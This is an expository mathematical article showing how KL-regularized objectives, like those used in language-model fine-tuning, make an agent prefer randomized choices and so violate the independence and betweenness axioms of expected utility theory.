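# KL-regularized objectives and the independence axiom of expected utility

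## Lotteries, the expected-utility axioms and KL divergence

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice among gambles. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from a short list of axioms about preference. The most disputed of these axioms is independence, which roughly requires that a component shared by two gambles make no difference to which of them is better.

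With a KL-regularized objective, the agent instead picks a probability for each of its options, and its score is the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as those probabilities move away from a fixed reference distribution. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. An agent with this objective can prefer a random choice between two options to either option alone, which the independence axiom rules out. How serious this conflict is depends on what the agent randomizes over and who does the randomizing, and both questions need exact definitions.

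### Lotteries and mixtures

A lottery is a probability distribution over a set of options or outcomes. With two options, A and B, the lottery (3/4, 1/4) yields A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A pure option is a lottery that puts probability 1 on a single option, so A is the lottery (1, 0).

The mixture of two lotteries p and q, with a weight α between 0 and 1, is the lottery αp + (1−α)q, which gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1−α)q(x). Li (2025) gives an example with three outcomes in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a machine-checked proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In it, p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) has weight 0.6 and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has weight 0.4. The first outcome then has probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation for the other two gives the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

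A mixture of p and q can be pictured as a two-stage gamble, in which a first draw selects p or q and a second draw plays out the selected lottery. The two are different objects, and treating them as equivalent requires reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the single lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, suppose a fair coin gives the agent A on heads and the lottery (1/2, 1/2) on tails. Under reduction, this is equivalent to (3/4, 1/4). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats reduction as a technical assumption of the theorem, separate from the axioms on preference. An agent who cares when or by whom the uncertainty is resolved may reject the equivalence.

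### The four axioms and the theorem

The modern statement of the theorem has four axioms. In each of them p, q and s stand for any lotteries.

1. Completeness: the agent ranks p above q, or q above p, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as s, then p is at least as good as s.
3. Continuity: if p ranks above q and q above s, then some mixture of p and s ranks above q, and some other mixture of p and s ranks below it.
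4. Independence: p ranks above q exactly when αp + (1−α)s ranks above αq + (1−α)s, for every s and every α above 0 and up to 1.

Given completeness, the fourth axiom also covers indifference. If neither p nor q ranks above the other, then neither of the two mixtures ranks above the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left this axiom implicit. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, it first appeared in print in 1950, in work by Jacob Marschak and John Nash.

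The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

U(p) = Σ p(x) u(x).

The function u is unique up to a change of zero point and scale. U multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results, so it is linear in the probabilities. This linearity comes from the independence axiom, and Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes the two properties as equivalent.

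The value of a lottery is linear in its probabilities, but the theorem does not require u to be linear in money. An agent may value a second million dollars less than the first, in which case u is a concave function of wealth and the agent is risk-averse. This concavity describes how u varies across outcomes, so it does not affect linearity in the probabilities.

Linearity settles the question of mixtures in one line:

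U(αp + (1−α)q) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If A has utility 1 and B has utility 0, then the lottery (3/4, 1/4) has utility 3/4, which is less than the utility of A. An expected-utility maximizer is willing to toss a coin between two options only when they have equal utility, and the coin toss then has the same utility as either option.

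The axioms constrain the agent's ranking of lotteries, and many formulas can express the same ranking. If utilities are non-negative, for example, the square root of U ranks lotteries in the same order as U, even though it is not linear in the probabilities. A formula can therefore be nonlinear in the probabilities without violating independence. But ranking a mixture of two lotteries above both of them violates independence, whatever formula produced the ranking.

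### Why a shared component should not matter

Machina sets out the usual defence of independence as follows. An agent will receive s if a coin lands tails and either p or q if it lands heads, and must choose between p and q before the toss. If the coin lands tails, the choice makes no difference. If it lands heads, the choice is simply between p and q. So the agent should choose as it would with no coin involved, whatever s is. By reduction of compound lotteries, choosing between p and q on heads is the same as choosing between the mixtures αp + (1−α)s and αq + (1−α)s, where α is the probability of heads. The agent should therefore rank the mixtures as it ranks p and q, which is the independence axiom.

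One defence of the independence axiom is that only one outcome of a lottery will occur, so an agent has no reason to treat probabilities as complements. Bread and butter can be worth more together than separately because a person eats them together, but the outcomes of a lottery never occur together. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, attribute this defence to Marschak and to the economist Paul Samuelson. The defence is strong if the agent cares only about the outcome that occurs. It is much weaker if the agent also cares about the distribution the outcome came from, which is what a KL term penalizes.

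A second defence concerns plans. The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that independence follows from two conditions on choices made in stages. The first is that the agent carries out the plans it makes. The second is that, at each stage, only what is still possible affects its choice. An agent that accepts both and violates independence will want one thing before the coin lands and another after, and a trader could charge it for switching each time. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* accepts the derivation but rejects the second condition. An agent that sticks to its original plan, even when the plan no longer looks best, can violate independence without giving the trader anything to exploit. The reply works, but such an agent must let branches that did not happen influence what it does.

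### Betweenness and dominance

Betweenness is a weaker axiom than independence. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, states it as follows. If p ranks above q, then every mixture αp + (1 − α)q with 0 < α < 1 ranks below p and above q. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between each of them and every mixture of the two.

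Independence implies betweenness, and the proof only needs the right choice of s. Suppose p ranks above q.

- Set s = q. Independence gives that αp + (1−α)q ranks above αq + (1−α)q, which is simply q.
- Set s = p, and give it the weight α. Independence gives that (1−α)p + αp, which is simply p, ranks above (1−α)q + αp.

The mixture therefore ranks strictly between p and q. If p and q tie, replacing preference with indifference in the first step shows that the mixture ties with them.

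First-order stochastic dominance is the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery. If A is better than B, then (3/4, 1/4) is better than (1/2, 1/2), and the pure option A is better than every lottery that gives B any chance. Expected-utility maximizers satisfy this principle, and so do the agents Dekel describes, who satisfy betweenness and some standard conditions but not necessarily independence.

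### The probability triangle

With three outcomes, these axioms can be shown on a graph. Each lottery is a point, with the probability of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best on the vertical. The remaining probability is that of the middle outcome. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle whose corners each give one outcome for certain, with the middle outcome at the right angle, the worst at the other end of the base and the best at the top. Moving up shifts probability from the middle outcome to the best, and moving left shifts it from the worst to the middle, so by dominance the agent prefers points further up and further left.

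An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent ranks equally. For an expected-utility maximizer with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the worst, middle and best outcomes, moving right in the triangle lowers expected utility by u₂ − u₁ per unit of probability, and moving up raises it by u₃ − u₂. Indifference lines therefore have slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). This slope doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the lines are straight and parallel throughout the triangle.

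Under betweenness the lines are still straight, because if two lotteries tie then every point on the segment joining them ties as well. But nothing makes one line parallel to the next. This is the gap between the two axioms, and a rule called weighted utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) presents as an example of the betweenness family, falls into it. Each outcome has a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

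V(p) = Σ p(x) w(x) u(x) / Σ p(x) w(x).

The V of a mixture is always some weighted average of the V's of its components, so betweenness holds. Independence can fail, for example in two pairs of gambles made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. Their outcomes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million, which for illustration have utilities 0, 0.87 and 1 and weights 2, 1 and 1.

| Pair | Gamble | V |
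|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 0.870 |
| First | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | 0.866 |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% of nothing | 0.051 |
| Second | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% of nothing | 0.053 |

The agent violates independence by taking the certain $1 million in the first pair and the gamble that could pay $5 million in the second. Both gambles in the first pair contain an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second pair. Independence requires the agent to ignore the shared part, and so to choose the same way both times.

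The triangle shows why the agent's preference switches between the two pairs. In each pair, the segment joining the two gambles has a slope of 10. Near the first pair, the agent's indifference lines have a slope of about 13.4, so the riskier gamble falls on the worse side of the line through the safer one. Near the second pair, their slope is about 7.1, so the riskier gamble falls on the better side. If the indifference lines were parallel, they would be steeper than 10 near both pairs or near neither.

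Burghart and colleagues show that independence is equivalent to the combination of two separate conditions. Betweenness makes the indifference lines straight, and a condition they call homotheticity makes those straight lines parallel. Homotheticity requires that two equally ranked lotteries remain equally ranked when each is mixed with the worst outcome in the same proportion. An agent can satisfy homotheticity but violate betweenness, in which case its indifference lines are curved. If they bend so that the segment between two equally ranked lotteries lies on the preferred side of the curve through them, the agent strictly prefers mixtures of the two lotteries to either one, which both independence and betweenness rule out.

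### Entropy, KL divergence and the objective

Two measures from information theory complete the list. The Shannon entropy of a distribution π measures how spread out it is:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x),

where log is the natural logarithm and 0 log 0 counts as 0. The lottery (3/4, 1/4) has an entropy of about 0.562. A pure option has an entropy of 0, and over two options the maximum is log 2, about 0.693, at (1/2, 1/2).

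KL divergence measures how far π lies from a reference distribution π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an option that π₀ excludes. For π = (3/4, 1/4) and the uniform reference (1/2, 1/2), it comes to

(3/4) log(3/2) + (1/4) log(1/2) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

This divergence equals log 2 minus the entropy of π, or 0.693 − 0.562. In general, the divergence from a uniform reference over n options is log n minus the entropy. Penalizing it is therefore the same, up to a constant, as rewarding the agent for entropy.

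The KL-regularized objective puts the pieces together. With a reward r(x) for each option and a positive number β that sets the weight of the penalty, it is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π₀).

If A has reward 1, B has reward 0, the reference is uniform and β = 1, then the lottery (3/4, 1/4) scores 0.750 − 0.131 = 0.619. Developers of language models use objectives of this form in fine-tuning, with the starting model as the reference. Economists use them to describe people whose choices are noisy or for whom thinking takes effort, and researchers in reinforcement learning use the entropy version to keep an agent trying different actions.

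The first term of J is an expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities, but the second term, the KL penalty, is nonlinear. J still assigns every lottery a number, so a ranking by J is complete and transitive. If the reference distribution gives every option positive probability, J is also continuous in the probabilities, so the ranking satisfies the continuity axiom and only independence is in doubt.

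## Choosing between two options under a KL penalty

With only two options, one number describes a lottery: the probability p that it yields A. In the example above, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, the reference is uniform and β = 1. The KL-regularized objective is then

J(p) = p − [p log(2p) + (1−p) log(2(1−p))].

The first term is the expected reward, which rises linearly with p. The bracket is the KL penalty, which is 0 at p = 1/2 and grows in both directions, reaching log 2 (about 0.693) at p = 0 and p = 1, where one option is certain.

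| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 35.2% | 0.352 | 0.045 | 0.307 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.007 |
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Both pure options incur the same penalty, so A scores higher than B by 1, the difference between their rewards. But a fair coin toss between them scores 0.193 higher than A, because it reduces the expected reward by 0.5 and the penalty by 0.693. The best lottery gives A a probability of 73.1%.

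### How the example breaks both axioms

A ranks above B, so betweenness requires any mixture of the two to rank between them. The 50/50 mixture violates this because it scores 0.500, higher than A's 0.307.

Independence fails on the same three numbers. In the axiom, let p = A, q = B, s = A and α = 1/2. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing B with A gives the half-half lottery. Since A ranks above B, independence requires A to rank above the half-half lottery, but A ranks below it.

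The example also breaks the part of betweenness that covers ties. The lottery with a 35.2% chance of A scores the same as A for certain, so every mixture of the two should tie with them, but every such mixture scores higher.

The agent prefers A to a lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B, by 0.307 to 0.007, so it does not favor randomness in general. It also prefers that lottery to B, so the lottery ranks between the two, as betweenness requires. Betweenness fails only for mixtures that give A a probability above 35.2% and below 100%. But the axioms cover all mixtures, so one failure is enough to violate them.

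J also violates first-order stochastic dominance if A counts as a better outcome than B, because once A's probability reaches 73.1%, shifting any more probability from B to A lowers J.

### Why J is strictly concave

The example used one pair of rewards and one reference. To see whether another choice would have avoided the problem, it helps to separate the parts of J that are linear in the probabilities from the part that is not:

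J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) + β log π₀(x)] − β Σ π(x) log π(x).

This assumes that π₀ gives every option a positive probability. If π₀ gives an option zero probability, choosing it with any positive probability makes the penalty infinite, so we can drop that option from the list.

The first sum is linear, so all of the curvature comes from the second sum, which applies t log t to each probability. A function is strictly convex if its value at a mixture of two different points is always less than the weighted average of its values at those points, and strictly concave if it is always more. The first derivative of t log t is log t + 1, and the second derivative is 1/t. Since 1/t is positive for every t above 0, t log t is strictly convex there.

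The point t = 0 needs its own check, because the derivative does not exist there and every pure option gives probability 0 to something. Take a mixture with weight α on some s > 0 and weight 1−α on 0. At the mixture, the function equals

αs log(αs) = αs log s + αs log α.

The weighted average of the values of t log t at the two points is αs log s. Since log α is negative, the value at the mixture is lower, and the function is strictly convex on the whole interval from 0 to 1.

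Two different lotteries assign different probabilities to at least one option. The convexity inequality for t log t is strict for that option and holds at least weakly for the others, so Σ π(x) log π(x) is strictly convex in π. Multiplying this sum by −β makes it strictly concave, and adding the linear terms does not change that. J is therefore strictly concave for any rewards and reference. Because the proof relies on the strict convexity of t log t, it does not carry over to penalties built on divergences that are convex but not strictly convex.

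The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, gives the same result where all the probabilities are positive. Each term in the second sum involves only one probability, so the mixed derivatives are zero and the Hessian is −β diag(1/π(x)). If the agent shifts its probabilities in a direction h, the second derivative of J along that direction is

−β Σ h(x)²/π(x),

which is negative for any h other than zero. In the example, moving probability from B to A means h = (1, −1), and the second derivative is −1/(p(1−p)). It equals −4 at the fair coin and becomes more negative towards either pure option.

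The curvature also has a minimum size. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same matrix and finds that Σ h(x)²/π(x) is at least (Σ |h(x)|)² for any probability distribution π. With two options this bound is 4, which J attains at the fair coin. So J's curvature is never close to zero, and J doesn't behave like an expected utility in any region of lotteries.

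### The concavity gap

The concavity gap is the amount by which J at a mixture exceeds the weighted average of J over its components. Write m for the mixture απ₁ + (1−α)π₂. The gap is

J(m) − αJ(π₁) − (1−α)J(π₂).

A linear function has the same value at a mixture as the weighted average of its values at the components, so the rewards cancel, and so do the terms in log π₀. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) states the general rule: adding a linear function or a constant does not affect a gap of this kind. What remains is entropy:

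β [H(m) − αH(π₁) − (1−α)H(π₂)].

To turn this into KL divergences, split the entropy of the mixture into two parts. Since m is the weighted average of π₁ and π₂,

H(m) = −α Σ π₁(x) log m(x) − (1−α) Σ π₂(x) log m(x).

Subtracting αH(π₁) adds α Σ π₁(x) log π₁(x), which combines with the first part to give α KL(π₁‖m). The second part works the same way. The concavity gap is therefore exactly

β [α KL(π₁‖m) + (1−α) KL(π₂‖m)].

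An equation known as the compensation identity, which appears in *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020), gives the same result without passing through entropy:

α KL(π₁‖π₀) + (1−α) KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(m‖π₀) + α KL(π₁‖m) + (1−α) KL(π₂‖m).

The left-hand side is the average penalty on the two components, and the first term on the right is the penalty on their mixture. Their difference is the reduction in penalty from mixing, and it does not depend on π₀. Changing the reference changes which lotteries the agent prefers, but not how much more a mixture scores than the average of its components. Changing the rewards does not affect this gap either, but changing β scales it.

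Suppose a coin lands heads with probability α, and the agent draws its option from π₁ on heads and from π₂ on tails. The bracket equals the mutual information between the coin and the option, which measures how much an observer who sees the option learns about the coin. The concavity gap is therefore β times this mutual information. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), an astronomy paper, gives the version for a fair coin, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence lies between 0 and one bit, or log 2 in natural units.

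For the pure options A and B, an observer who sees the option knows exactly how the coin landed, so the gap takes its largest possible value for a fair coin, 0.693. In the table, the average of J(A) and J(B) is −0.193, and adding 0.693 gives 0.500, which matches the value for the coin flip.

If a fair coin instead chooses between the lotteries (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), the resulting option gives only partial information about how the coin landed. The two lotteries score 0.619 and 0.119, which average to 0.369, and their mixture still scores 0.500, so the gap falls to 0.131. If the two lotteries were identical, the option would give no information about the coin and the gap would be 0.

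The gap vanishes only when the two lotteries are identical. *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) proves this for continuous distributions, and the proof also works option by option. Each option x contributes α(1−α)(π₁(x) − π₂(x))² times a positive factor, so the gap is positive if the lotteries differ on any option.

The gap for a fair coin can be bounded using the total variation distance d between the two lotteries, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The minimum curvature from the previous section implies a gap of at least βd²/2, and *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) recovers an upper bound of βd log 2. For the lotteries (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), d is 1/2, so the gap must lie between 0.125β and 0.347β. The actual gap is 0.131β, close to the lower bound.

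### Why a gap is not yet a violation

In reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus raises the value of a choice above the weighted average of the options' values. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that the bonus violates independence at every point where the agent chooses. The options there already have values on an expected-utility scale, so independence requires a lottery's value to equal the weighted average.

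Strict concavity alone does not show that an agent's ranking of lotteries violates the independence axiom. For example, if p is the probability of A, the square root of p is strictly concave, but it ranks lotteries over A and B exactly as expected utility does when A has the higher utility.

With three or more options, strict concavity guarantees a violation of betweenness. The lotteries then form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and a continuous function on such a shape must take the same value at two different points. The agent is indifferent between those two lotteries, but by strict concavity it strictly prefers any mixture of them to either one, whereas betweenness requires it to be indifferent.

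With two options, we must also show that J peaks strictly between the pure options. In the example, the peak is at 73.1%. Next, we find the peak in general.

### The optimal distribution

The agent chooses the probabilities that maximize J, subject to the constraint that they sum to 1. The standard method is to add a multiple λ of the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, carries this out in full. The condition for each option is

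r(x) − β [log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) exp((λ−β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every option, so its only role is to make the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal distribution is therefore

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

J is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. In the example, A has weight e/2 ≈ 1.359 and B has weight 0.5. Their sum Z is 1.859, so A's probability is 1.359/1.859 ≈ 73.1%.

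The condition for the maximum has a useful reading. Rearranged, it gives

r(x) − β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) = β log Z

for every option x. The left-hand side is the option's reward less a charge for choosing it more often than the reference does. At the optimum, this net reward is the same for every option. A has reward 1 and a charge of log(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.380, which leaves 0.620. B has reward 0, but the agent chooses it less often than the reference does, so its charge is negative and it also nets 0.620. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, find a condition of the same form for a wide class of models of random choice: utility plus a constant equals the marginal cost of probability.

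The odds between two options make the roles of reward and reference clear:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The agent multiplies the reference odds by an exponential function of the difference in reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls this "exponentially tilting" the reference. In the example, the reference odds are 1 and the multiplier is e, so the agent chooses A about 2.72 times as often as B.

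The agent can favor the option with the lower reward if the reference policy π₀ strongly favors it. If π₀ gives A a probability of only 10%, with the same rewards and β, the agent chooses A with probability 23.2%. It also prefers choosing B with certainty to choosing A with certainty, because choosing option x with certainty scores r(x) + β log π₀(x), which is −1.303 for A and −0.105 for B.

The weight β sets the balance between the two influences. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call 1/β optimization pressure. They calculate that, as it first rises above zero, each option's probability changes at a rate equal to its reference probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward under the reference. For A in the example, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. At β = 10 the pressure is 0.1, so A's probability should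 be about 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.525, which matches the exact formula to three decimal places. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives A a probability of 0.99995.

The best attainable score, β log Z, approaches the highest reward when the penalty is very light and the average reward under the reference when the penalty is very heavy (Ortega and Lee, 2014, *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*). In the example, those limits are 1 and 0.5. The best score is 0.931 at β = 0.1, 0.620 at β = 1 and 0.512 at β = 10.

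### Why the optimum is never pure

The formula for π\* multiplies a positive reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive. So π\* gives some probability to every option that π₀ allows, and if π₀ allows two or more, π\* is never deterministic.

The reason is that the penalty changes steeply when the probability of B is near zero. If the agent starts from A for certain and moves a small probability ε to B, it loses ε in expected reward in the example. The penalty falls by the entropy of the new lottery, which is about ε log(1/ε) + ε for small ε. The net gain is therefore about ε log(1/ε), or log(1/ε) per unit of probability moved.

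| Probability moved to B | Gain in J | Gain per unit of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00092 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000014 | 13.8 |

The gain per unit of probability grows without limit as ε shrinks. With other rewards, the loss per unit is r(A) − r(B), which is fixed, so the gain exceeds it for small enough ε. The agent therefore always does better by giving an unused option at least a tiny chance, however bad that option is. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) proves more generally that, at any distribution that leaves some options unused, the slope of negative entropy towards a distribution that uses all of them is minus infinity.

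Strict concavity alone does not guarantee that the agent randomizes or violates independence. Economists have also used a quadratic penalty, equal to η times the sum of the squared probabilities. In the two-option example, with η = 1/4, the score is p − [p² + (1−p)²]/4. This is strictly concave, but its slope, 3/2 − p, is positive all the way to p = 1. The agent therefore chooses A for certain and ranks lotteries over A and B as an expected-utility maximizer would. This happens because the quadratic penalty has a finite slope at zero probability, so a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude such cases from their main definition by requiring the penalty's slope to be minus infinity at zero.

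The KL penalty meets that requirement, so for any rewards, any β > 0 and any reference that allows at least two options, π\* is a mixture of pure options that scores higher on J than every one of them. Under betweenness, no mixture is better than its best component. So an agent that maximizes J under these conditions violates betweenness and therefore independence.

Ortega and Lee set out the same contrast in terms of where the best choice lies. Under expected utility, some pure option is always among the best choices. With the KL term, the best choice is generally in the interior of the set of lotteries. (They also show that the objective is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary.)

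### Closeness to a target

The formula for π\* leads to a simpler way of writing J. The condition that net rewards are equal at the optimum rearranges to

r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z.

Substitute this for the reward in J(π). The terms in log π₀(x) cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is a constant, so a lottery's score depends only on its divergence from π\*. The agent therefore ranks lotteries by how close they are to π\*.

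This matches the example, where the constant β log Z is 0.620 and each option's value is that constant minus its divergence from the target, (0.731, 0.269). The half-half lottery has a divergence of 0.120, which gives 0.500. A for certain has a divergence of 0.313, which gives 0.307, and B for certain has a divergence of 1.313, which gives −0.693. The half-half lottery beats A because it is closer to the target.

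This also proves without calculus that π\* is the unique maximum. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches β log Z only at π\*. Marklund and colleagues prove their version of the result this way. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives the result and several other standard ones from one equation and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Dymetman notes that researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training reached the exponential formula by separate routes. The same identity appears in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where π is the distribution of a language model's outputs.

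An agent's ranking of lotteries is therefore not enough to determine its rewards and its reference separately. Suppose a second agent has no rewards and its reference is (0.731, 0.269), which is the target of the agent in the example. The second agent's score is −KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is its reference. The two agents rank every lottery in the same order, even though only the first is rewarded for A.

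An observer can use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to recover an expected-utility maximizer's utilities from how it ranks lotteries, but a KL-regularized agent's ranking determines only π\*. The reward r is therefore not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for these lotteries, even though J contains the expected value of r.

The closeness formula also gives the shape of the indifference curves. If we add a third option C with reward 0.5 to the example and keep the reference uniform, the target is 50.6% A, 30.7% C and 18.6% B, which lies inside the probability triangle. Lotteries with the same divergence from the target tie, so the indifference curves are loops around it, and smaller loops have higher scores. The loops are complete for scores between 0.375 and the maximum of 0.582. Curves for lower scores run into the sides of the triangle.

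Independence and betweenness both require straight indifference curves, but the curves here are loops. Any mixture of two lotteries on the same loop lies inside it, where every lottery is better than both. Moving up or left in the triangle is an improvement under dominance, but once the agent has reached its target, such a move takes it away from that target.

Repeated choice shows the difference between the two standards. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks among options whose rewards it does not know at first. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) measures the learner's regret, or shortfall from the best possible, using J instead of reward alone. The closeness formula gives a regret of β KL(π‖π\*) in each round.

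A learner that knows the rewards in the example has no regret in reward if it always picks A, but it falls short by 0.313 in J every round. If it plays π\* instead, it has no regret in J but gives up 0.269 of expected reward every round. The paper warns that a learner with very low regret in J might therefore not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense, which is measured in reward.

### What the agent gains by mixing

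A pure option x gives probability 1 to x, so its divergence from the target is −log π\*(x). The best pure option is the one with the largest π\*(x), and the agent's gain from using π\* instead is

J(π\*) − J(best pure option) = −β log(largest π\*(x)).

In the example, this is −log 0.731 ≈ 0.313, the difference between 0.620 and 0.307. In the next table, A has a higher reward and everything else is unchanged.

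| Reward of A | π\*(A) | J of A for certain | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.307 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.307 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 9.307 | 0.00005 |

With n options, the largest π\*(x) is at least 1/n, so the gain is at most β log n. It reaches that limit when π\* is uniform, for example when all the rewards are equal and the reference is uniform. With a hundred equally good options, a uniform reference and β = 1, the gain is about 4.6.

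The concavity gap, which is the difference between J at the half-half mixture and the average of J(A) and J(B), stays at 0.693 in every row of the table because it does not depend on the rewards. The slope of the straight line from J(B) to J(A) does change. When that line is steep, adding the same curve to it produces a peak very close to A.

With rewards of 10 and 0, the fair coin toss scores 5.000, far worse than A. A mixture beats A only if it gives B a probability below about 0.012%. At the optimum, the agent picks B about once in 22,000 choices. This still violates independence, but an observer would have trouble detecting it. Fudenberg and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's remark that no data can distinguish a probability of zero from one that is positive but small.

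## People who choose a coin flip over either option

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, even if nothing has changed. Economists usually explain this by saying that the person's tastes vary from moment to moment or that the person makes mistakes. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina proposed instead that the person has a fixed preference over lotteries, and that the lottery they like best is a mixture of the options. They carry out that mixture by varying their answers.

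The KL-regularized agent fits this description. Its ranking of lotteries never changes, and it picks A 73.1% of the time because that mixture scores higher than any other lottery. Machina's proposal relies on convex preferences, meaning that an agent that finds two lotteries equally good likes any mixture of them at least as much. The KL-regularized agent's preferences are convex because its objective J is concave.

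### Machina's local utility

In 1982 Machina had found a way to apply expected-utility tools to preferences that are nonlinear in the probabilities. At some lottery π, take the derivative of the agent's score with respect to the probability of each outcome. For small changes to π, the agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer whose utilities are these derivatives, which Machina called the local utility function. For J it is

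U(x; π) = r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − β.

An expected-utility maximizer has the same local utility function at every lottery, whereas for the KL-regularized agent, an option's local utility falls as its probability rises.

| Probability of A | Local utility of A | Local utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 73.1% | −0.380 | −0.380 |
| 90% | −0.588 | 0.609 |

At the fair coin, A's local utility is 1 higher than B's, so the agent gains by moving probability to A. With 90% on A, B's is about 1.2 higher, so the agent gains by moving some back. At π\* the two are equal. For any rewards and any reference, every option has the same net reward at π\*, β log Z, and so the same local utility, β log Z − β. A small shift of probability therefore does not change J to first order.

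Machina also showed that a smooth preference respects first-order stochastic dominance if and only if none of its local utility functions ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If A is the better outcome, the KL-regularized agent fails this condition at 90%.

### Theories that keep betweenness

An agent can violate independence without preferring a mixture of two options to both of them. Weighted utility belongs to a family of theories, developed by Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel in the 1980s, that keep betweenness. In Dekel's version, the utility function can change from one indifference line to the next but stays the same along each line. These theories cannot describe the KL-regularized agent, which violates betweenness. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, point out that they also cannot describe anyone who strictly prefers to randomize.

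Rank-dependent utility also drops betweenness, but it often makes agents dislike mixtures. It applies a function f to the probability of getting at least a given outcome, and uses the results to weight outcomes. If f is convex, the agent is pessimistic and gives bad outcomes extra weight. Such an agent never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its components, and may find it worse than either.

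### Additive perturbed utility

The KL-regularized agent belongs to a family of models that Fudenberg and colleagues call additive perturbed utility. From a menu of items, the agent chooses the probabilities p that maximize

Σ [u(x) p(x) − c(p(x))],

where u is a utility function and c is a strictly convex cost whose slope goes to minus infinity at zero. The cost function is the same for every item and every menu. Setting c(p) = βp log p gives the entropy bonus. A non-uniform reference also fits, as long as it keeps the same proportions in every menu, because β log π₀(x) can then count as part of u(x).

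An observer can test for this model without knowing u or c. At the optimum,

u(x) + λ(M) = c′(P(x|M)),

where P(x|M) is the probability of choosing x from the menu M, and λ(M) depends only on the menu. Since c′ is increasing, one choice probability is larger than another exactly when its sum u + λ is larger.

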